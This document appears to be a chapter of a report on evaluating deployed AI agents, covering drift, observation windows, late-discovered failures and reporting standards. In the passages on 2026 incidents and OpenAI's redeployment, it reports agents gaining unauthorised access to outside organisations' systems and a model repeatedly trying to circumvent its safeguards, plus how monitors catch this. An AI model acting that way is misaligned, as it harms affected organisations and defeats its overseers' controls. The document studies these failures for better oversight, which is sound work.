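Human reviewers can also distort a trend. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer, who joined in May, gave scores that averaged 0.79 standard deviations below another's on the same batches. The raw scores showed almost no trend, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations. They could make this adjustment because one reviewer had scored every batch, including nine that the stricter reviewer also scored.

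The firm released three updates to the agent during the study, but these don't explain most of the change in its scores. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release, in April. It is impossible to tell from the data whether that release took several weeks to have its full effect, someone changed a setting outside the code repository, the supplier updated a model without changing its name, or the candidates were different.

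Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long an evaluation stays useful. If the firm had stopped both evaluating and releasing updates, then after about five weeks its uncertainty about the agent would have been as large as the effect of the largest release. The 95% interval runs from one to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came from the single step in late May. The five-week figure isn't a rule for other firms, but the result supports evaluating agents on a schedule as well as after each release.

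The paper gives a formula for the best interval between evaluations, √(2*c*/(κ*q*)). Here *c* is the cost of one evaluation, *q* measures how fast the agent's performance drifts, and κ converts uncertainty about that performance into money. If an evaluation costs €1,000, and every week since the last one adds €500 to the weekly cost of relying on old information, the best interval is √(2,000/500), or two weeks. If evaluations cost a quarter as much, the best interval is half as long. The formula assumes that each evaluation's error is small compared with the drift between evaluations.

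### Short windows or long follow-up

Some people conclude that long windows are a poor use of effort when agents change often. If the invoice firm replaces the model every 30 days, a 90-day window covers three versions, and the data from the first 60 days describe versions the firm no longer uses. Short checks also let the firm correct faults before they do much damage. A fault that causes one wrong payment a day leads to two wrong payments if the firm finds it after two days, and 60 if the firm waits for a 60-day review.

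In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) add that an agent can get worse without anyone editing it, for example when a permission expires or a supplier updates a model. They describe an agent in an aerospace company's legal department that had started to handle sensitive work, although nobody there could say how anyone would notice if it stopped working properly. They recommend automatic checks on a schedule and after every relevant change, with stricter checks for more important agents. More frequent checks find faults sooner but cost more and produce more noise. The evidence for their own system is limited to six scenarios they wrote.

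Others favour long follow-up because slow failures can persist after an update. If an agent stored false bank details in April, a new model may use them in July. An update can also cause a slow failure, as when AgingBench's replacement models lost stored facts over the following sessions. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the agent's conversations became better structured after the April release, but the estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% about four weeks after the release. A two-week check of conversation structure alone would have shown only the improvement. A defect in the recording software may explain part of the rise in failures.

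If every update restarts the observation window, a firm that updates monthly will never have more than 30 days of evidence. Short windows can also hide a gradual rise in failures. Suppose each monthly update raises the failure rate by 10%, and the firm treats the new rate as normal each time. No single rise, such as from 6.0 to 6.6 failures a month, would set off an alarm, but the rate would triple in a year. The firm should therefore keep the original rate as a fixed reference.

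Fast checks work best for faults that appear soon after a change. Faults that build up in something the update leaves in place, such as the agent's memory, also need longer follow-up. The invoice firm could check all 200 agents daily and follow 40 of them for at least 90 days, through every update. For each of the 40, it should record the age of the memory and the number of days on the current version. If an agent's model changes on day 30, then by day 45 the agent has spent 15 days on the new version, but its memory is 45 days old. A fault in that memory may appear then regardless of the new model.

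### Carrying exposure across versions

The firm doesn't always have to discard the exposure from before an update. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which old logs are informative about a changed agent. Nothing else may change, including the tools and any model served under a fixed name, and the agent must not behave differently because it knows about the change.

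Under these conditions, the firm can replay each old episode up to the first point where the new version would act differently. Suppose the firm adds a rule that ends an episode when the agent tries to pay an account that changed in the past 30 days. If 5,700 of the 6,000 June episodes contained no such attempt, their results apply in full to the new version. For the other 300, the firm can use the log to identify any harm done before the rule would have ended the episode, if the log records when each harmful action occurred.

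If the rule only refuses the payment and lets the agent try again, the firm can't tell from the log what the agent would have done next. It then has to rerun those 300 episodes from saved states or treat their results as unknown. If it treats them as unknown, the failure rate for that month could be anywhere between 0 and 5%, even if the other 5,700 episodes had no failures.

Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on agents doing computer tasks in an isolated environment. They counted breaking a stated policy as harm, and used a log of 7,200 episodes to predict the effect of two rules that let the agent try again.

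| Rule | Harm rate possible from the log alone | Prediction after rerunning the blocked episodes | Rate in live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4 to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 10.0 to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

With a maximum acceptable harm rate of 25%, the researchers couldn't determine from the log alone whether either rule was good enough. The reruns and the live runs both led them to reject the first rule and accept the second, and the reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both rules live. But when the researchers told the agent about a rule in its instructions, it abandoned more tasks than predicted from the old logs.

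In replays of 99 logged episodes, the old model reproduced all of them and the new model reproduced none. The firm therefore can't transfer the old results to the new model episode by episode. This doesn't mean that the new model fails more often, since it could take different steps and still do the work correctly.

The firm could instead give the old exposure a weight *w* between 0 and 1, so that the usable exposure is the new exposure plus *w* times the old. Suppose the firm has 6,000 failure-free agent-days with the old model and 1,000 with the new one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 333 agent-days if *w* is 0, one per 1,333 if it is 0.5, and one per 2,333 if it is 1.

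No formula gives the right weight for a new model. The firm should choose the weight before seeing the new results, justify it using the effects of similar past updates, and always report the bound for *w* = 0 as well. If three of its last ten model updates clearly changed the failure rate, a weight close to 1 would be hard to defend.

For gradual drift without a known update, the firm can base the weight on the estimate's age. If every two weeks of drift add as much variance as the original estimate had, an estimate that is *h* weeks old deserves a weight of 2/(2 + *h*), so 6,000 agent-days from four weeks ago count as 2,000. If a monitor detects a sudden break, however, the firm may have to suspend its earlier guarantees and rebuild them from new data, as Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*.

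The firm shouldn't discount known failures the way it discounts clean exposure. It should assume that an old fault is still present until someone repeats the case that triggered it and the new version handles it correctly. For a slow failure, the repeated case should start with a memory as old as the agent's was when it failed.

Which evidence carries over depends on what the firm changes and on the kind of failure it is worried about.

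| Change | What carries over | What restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New rule that ends certain episodes, unknown to the agent | Episodes in which the rule would not have acted, and the others up to the point where it would have | Nothing, if the log records when harm occurred |
| New model or major change to the instructions | Ages of the memories, known failures, and past exposure at a discount | Full-weight exposure |
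| New memory software with the old memories | Ages of the memories, and exposure for failures unrelated to memory | Exposure for failures in storing and finding facts |
| Empty memories with the same model and software | Exposure for failures unrelated to memory, and past records of how memories age | The age of every memory |
| New accounting system | Episodes that would not have used it, if the firm can identify them | Exposure for all other episodes |

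A firm can test its assumptions by leaving 20 randomly chosen agents on the old version for a month. If both groups get worse at the same time, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as a new invoice format. At the normal failure rate, the firm would expect less than one failure in the old group's 600 agent-days, so it should compare something more common, such as the number of entries that people correct. The test requires the old model to remain available, and the firm should move the 20 agents to the new version early if the update fixes a serious fault.

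## Writing and judging the evaluation report

When the invoice firm writes its report on June, it may not yet know about all of that month's failures. A supplier who didn't get paid might not complain until August. The firm therefore has to choose a *data cut-off*, the date after which it stops adding newly discovered failures to the report. An early cut-off can make June look better than it was. In 2026, AI developers took weeks or months to discover some serious failures.

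### How long discovery took in 2026

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency's security staff found the email the next day in an inbox for tips from the public.

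About 54 days passed before discovery and another 29 before the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for notifying the government so late and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

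Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates for both the incidents and the company's response. Its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

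Google's case is less well documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language article about the Medicare incident, mentions that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. It gives neither a source for the May date nor the date when Google found out.

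| Incident | Happened | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | Not given | Not given | By late September |

An OpenAI report on its June training and evaluation runs would have missed the Medicare incident if the data cut-off had been 31 July, but would have included it if the cut-off had been 31 August. A report should therefore state separately when each failure occurred, when it was discovered and when it was disclosed.

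The firm also has to define the date of discovery, because an incident may be reported before it is attributed to the firm's agents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it with AI agents, and OpenAI said nearly a week later that the agents were its own, according to MyJoyOnline. Similarly, a supplier might complain about a payment on 3 June, and an engineer might not trace the mistake to an agent until 20 June. For the correction below, the firm should use 20 June, because it counts a failure only once it knows that an agent caused it.

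### Correcting for late discovery

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count recent cases of a disease, because some reports are still on their way from doctors and laboratories. They divide each recent count by the share of cases that normally arrive by that age. If *n*ᵢ is the number of failures found so far from period *i*, and *F*(*a*ᵢ) is the share of failures normally found by age *a*ᵢ, the corrected total is

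*N* = Σ *n*ᵢ/*F*(*a*ᵢ).

Suppose the invoice firm sets its data cut-off at 30 June, the day the window closes, and has found eight failures.

| Date of failure | Average age on 30 June | Share normally found by that age | Found so far | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 June | About 25 days | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 11–20 June | About 15 days | 60% | 3 | 5 |
| 21–30 June | About 5 days | 20% | 1 | 5 |

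The agents appear to improve during June in the uncorrected counts. The correction removes this trend and raises the estimated failure rate from one per 750 agent-days to one per 400.

The estimate in the last row is very uncertain because it comes from multiplying a single failure by five. The 95% interval for the expected number of failures in those ten days runs from almost zero to about 28. The firm could wait until 31 July, which would delay the report by a month. By then even the most recent June failure would be a month old, and more than 80% of failures are normally found within that time.

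If the firm can't wait, it can leave out periods that are too recent to judge. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of content moderation, defines a period's *maturity* as the share of its reports that have arrived. It distinguishes a period with no finding from an uninformative one, and argues that evaluators should set the boundary between the two before extracting any data. With a minimum maturity of 50%, the firm would have reported on the first 20 days of June and marked the last ten as uninformative.

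The correction doesn't work for a clean record, because zero divided by 20% is still zero. The firm can instead reduce the exposure it counts. Each ten-day period contains 2,000 agent-days, so the effective exposure on 30 June is 2,000 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2), or 3,200 agent-days. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one failure per 1,070 agent-days instead of one per 2,000. This bound covers only failures that someone eventually finds. If half of all failures are never found, it becomes one per 530 agent-days.

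The firm has to estimate the shares from failures old enough for nearly all the late discoveries to have been made. Failures that both happen and are discovered in June have delays of at most 29 days, so their average delay understates the true average, just as the average complete gap between failures does. The firm can also plant wrong payments on known dates and record how long each takes to find. With either method, a new monitor or a change in how suppliers complain may make the old shares useless.

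The publicised incidents of 2026 can't supply these shares. They include only failures that someone found and made public, so the longest delays are missing. Disclosure can also depend on a journalist. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' hijacking of a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. According to Reuters, unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

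The known delays also depend heavily on when the companies began looking. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face incident, and so did OpenAI, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's review found activity on several Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal. Anthropic took only a day to find incidents that were up to three or four months old. If it had searched at the end of April, the delay for its earliest incidents could have been less than 30 days.

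There are also too few cases to estimate the correction. OpenAI took more than 30 days to find the Medicare incident, and Anthropic took more than 30 days to find its earliest incident. Even if these two were a random sample, they would be compatible, at the 95% level, with anywhere from zero to 78% of failures being found within 30 days. The correction factor could then be anything from 1.3 upward, with no upper limit.

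### What the report should state

The reader needs enough information to work out which failures the firm could have seen. The following table lists the minimum.

| Item | What to state | What the reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Window and clock | Start and end dates, episodes per agent, and the longest episode in steps or hours | Whether the window was long enough on the clock that matters |
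| Exposure | Number of agents, agent-days and episodes | How precise the estimated rate is |
| Ages of the agents | How many agents the firm observed at each age, and the ages of their memories | Whether a late failure could have appeared |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tools and memory software, with the date of each change | How much of the exposure applies to the current agent |
| Failure definition | The kinds of failure the firm looked for, and its rule for linking repeated ones | Whether zero means that the firm found nothing or didn't look |
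| Sampling and monitor sensitivity | Which episodes the firm reviewed, how it chose them, and how many known failures the monitoring caught | How many failures it may have missed |
| What ended each record | The number of agents that reached the closing date, retired, or stopped for another reason | Whether the firm removed agents that were likely to fail |
| Data cut-off | The date, and the share of failures normally found by then | How many June failures may still come to light |
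| Upper bound | The bound, its confidence level and its assumptions | How high the true rate could be |
| Longest pattern | The longest time between linked events that the firm could have recorded and connected, and any dates or outside events in the window | Which multi-episode patterns and triggers the report doesn't cover |

The failure definition needs particular care, because errors that nobody looked for should be reported as not measured rather than as zero. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI systems that write up medical consultations, lists biased or stigmatising language and problems with drug and code terminology as not measured because its reviewers did not search for them. If the invoice firm checks only account numbers and amounts, it should likewise list duplicate payments as not measured.

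The same audit compares rates only if they have the same denominator. It compares its finding of accidental omissions in 15.4% of notes with another study's 18% of notes, but not with rates per sentence or errors per case. The invoice firm could easily compare rates with different denominators by mistake. If one failed episode contains ten wrong payments, that is one failure when counting episodes and ten when counting payments, so a competitor could look better just by using the other unit.

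Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for red-team tests that find no harm. The invoice firm could also use several of these fields, such as exact counts of failures and trials in the same unit, the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, and the strongest claim the design supports. The template has no fields for calendar dates, the ages of agents or a data cut-off. These details matter less when a tester can score a prompt immediately, but a report on deployed agents needs them.

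Kaur thinks that laboratories already have all the data the template requires. That seems optimistic, since one field asks how often the test procedure would provoke harm from an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. The invoice firm's list has a similar weak point in monitor sensitivity. Most of the other items take little work if the firm has kept good records, and they fit in one paragraph:

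> From 1 to 30 June 2026, the firm observed 200 invoice agents, which all started on 1 June with empty memories and ran one episode a day until the window closed. The exposure was 6,000 agent-days and 6,000 episodes, the longest of which took 50 minutes. The model, instructions, tools and memory software did not change. The firm counted any payment to the wrong account or of the wrong amount as a failure, and did not look for other kinds. A program checked every payment, and reviewers read all the episodes of 20 agents that the firm had chosen at random in May. The firm also planted 20 wrong payments on dates spread over June, and its monitoring caught all of them by the data cut-off on 31 July. The firm found no other failures. If failures are independent and the hazard is constant, it can be 90% confident that unplanted failures occur less than once per 1,700 agent-days. This record gives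 no evidence about agents older than 30 days, patterns that take 30 days or more, changes of model, or invoices that arrive after a month end.

The bound is 3/(0.86 × 6,000), or one failure per 1,720 agent-days. It combines the rule of three with the 86% lower limit on sensitivity that follows from catching all 20 planted payments. Each estimate has 95% confidence and either could be wrong, so the firm can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

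If the firm had written only that 200 agents ran for a month without a failure, the statement would have been true, but readers couldn't have told from it that a fault could still occur on day 45.

If the firm had stopped six agents for making odd entries, it should also give the number and dates of the stops, the agent-days lost, and the range of possible failure rates.

### Judging a published statement

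On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards since redeployment began several weeks ago". It was referring to a long-running internal model that it had paused after the model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. The next table compares OpenAI's account with the list above.

| Item | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Window and clock | "Several weeks", with no start date; runs can last hours, days or weeks |
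| Exposure | Access was limited, with no number of users, runs or hours |
| Ages of the agents | No distribution of run lengths |
| Versions | OpenAI kept adjusting the safeguards during the period, with no dates |
| Failure definition | No definition of "serious", but three examples of low-severity incidents |
| Sampling and monitor sensitivity | The monitor reviews the whole run as it develops; in a replay of a small set of cases, the safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, with no percentages |
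| What ended each record | The monitor can pause a run, but OpenAI gives no number of pauses |
| Data cut-off | None |
| Upper bound | None |
| Longest pattern | Potentially a whole run; no information about patterns across runs |

The statement does provide limited but useful evidence that the new safeguards helped. OpenAI had seen this kind of misbehaviour during the first period of limited use and had added a monitor designed to catch it. If serious circumvention had still been common, OpenAI would probably have seen some.

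The evidence doesn't support a low failure rate, because there may have been very few runs. OpenAI's wording would be equally true after 50 runs, 1,000 or 20,000. If the monitor catches half of all serious circumventions, a clean record over 50 runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with serious circumvention in up to 12% of them. The limit is 0.6% with 1,000 runs and 0.03% with 20,000.

The length of the runs also matters. If "several weeks" means three, a two-week run can finish inside the window only if it starts in the first week. The observation might therefore cover mostly short runs, even though the long ones caused the concern.

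The definition of "serious" could also affect the result. In one incident, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI classed this incident as low severity, but a reader could reasonably consider it serious. A count of all incidents by severity would have let readers apply their own threshold.

Monitor sensitivity is difficult to estimate from the replay. OpenAI chose cases in which the model had already misbehaved, and these may be easier to recognise than a new kind of circumvention. It also notes that randomness and imperfect reconstruction mean a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour. Runs without misbehaviour don't test the monitor's sensitivity, so there may be fewer useful tests than replays.

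The safeguards changed during the window too. OpenAI made the first version conservative and then adjusted it to interrupt users less often. If most of the clean exposure came from the first version, it may be weak evidence of how well the later one works. Pauses by the monitor may also have ended runs that were about to go wrong, so the record doesn't show what the model would do without the monitor.

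Finally, several weeks may have been too short for OpenAI to discover problems. On 20 July, it hadn't yet found the Medicare incident of a month earlier. That agent was working in training and evaluation without the full safeguards, so the incident doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, and the new monitor should find problems much sooner. But OpenAI's record that summer is a good reason to ask for a later update with a stated data cut-off. OpenAI could also have added a sentence giving the start date, the number of runs, the length of the longest run and the number of pauses.

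### What developers usually report

Missing figures are common in published evaluations. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for one published claim of a zero or reassuring result from each of eight developers. Most of these claims are about whether a model can perform a dangerous task, not how often a deployed agent fails, but readers need a denominator for both kinds of claim.

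Three of the claims had one:

- OpenAI reported that o3-mini succeeded in none of ten attempts at one task.
- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four challenges, with 30 attempts at each.
- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 challenges, with between five and 30 attempts at each.

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini without giving the number of tests or an exact count of defects. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest whole per cent, 0% could mean four defects in 1,000 tests. Singh found no suitable document among 50 news posts from Mistral AI, the eighth developer.

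Even the three complete counts are hard to compare. If OpenAI's ten attempts were independent, the upper bound on o3-mini's success rate at that task is 26%. Anthropic's 30 failed attempts at each of four challenges give an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of success per attempt at any one challenge. But if the four challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the model might still solve up to 53% of such challenges within 30 attempts. Singh warns against using counts of challenges and counts of attempts interchangeably.

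The audit can't show how common missing denominators are. For each developer, Singh preferred the earliest document that gave a count and a zero or near-zero result, and all seven selected documents date from 2025. A developer that left out a denominator in one claim may have given it elsewhere. Preferring documents with counts should, if anything, have made reporting look better than it usually is.

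Kaur's preliminary review reached a similar conclusion. In nine public disclosures from AI developers, only one result gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm, and none gave the information about clustering needed to interpret it. Singh may have found more complete counts because Singh included tests of capability, while Kaur counted only rates of harm.

Anthropic's account of its July review is better than most of these examples. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or one in 23,500, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. It also disclosed that four of the six affected the same organisation, which shows that the failures clustered. The account does not give the review's sensitivity. The rate applies only to security tests in which the model had instructions to break into a system, so it can't be used for ordinary work.

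*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, vary in content and style between developers, between evaluators, and even between reports from the same developer. They often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about methods. The paper also cites analyses that found reporting quality declined over time.

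The law is unlikely to require providers to report exposure, monitor sensitivity and data cut-off with their results any time soon. As Singh notes, Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a system for monitoring them after they reach the market. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also calls for monitoring after deployment. But a provider could set up such monitoring and still publish a result without these figures. A customer who wants them should ask before the observation starts, because a supplier that didn't record the agents' ages or why runs stopped may be unable to reconstruct that information later.
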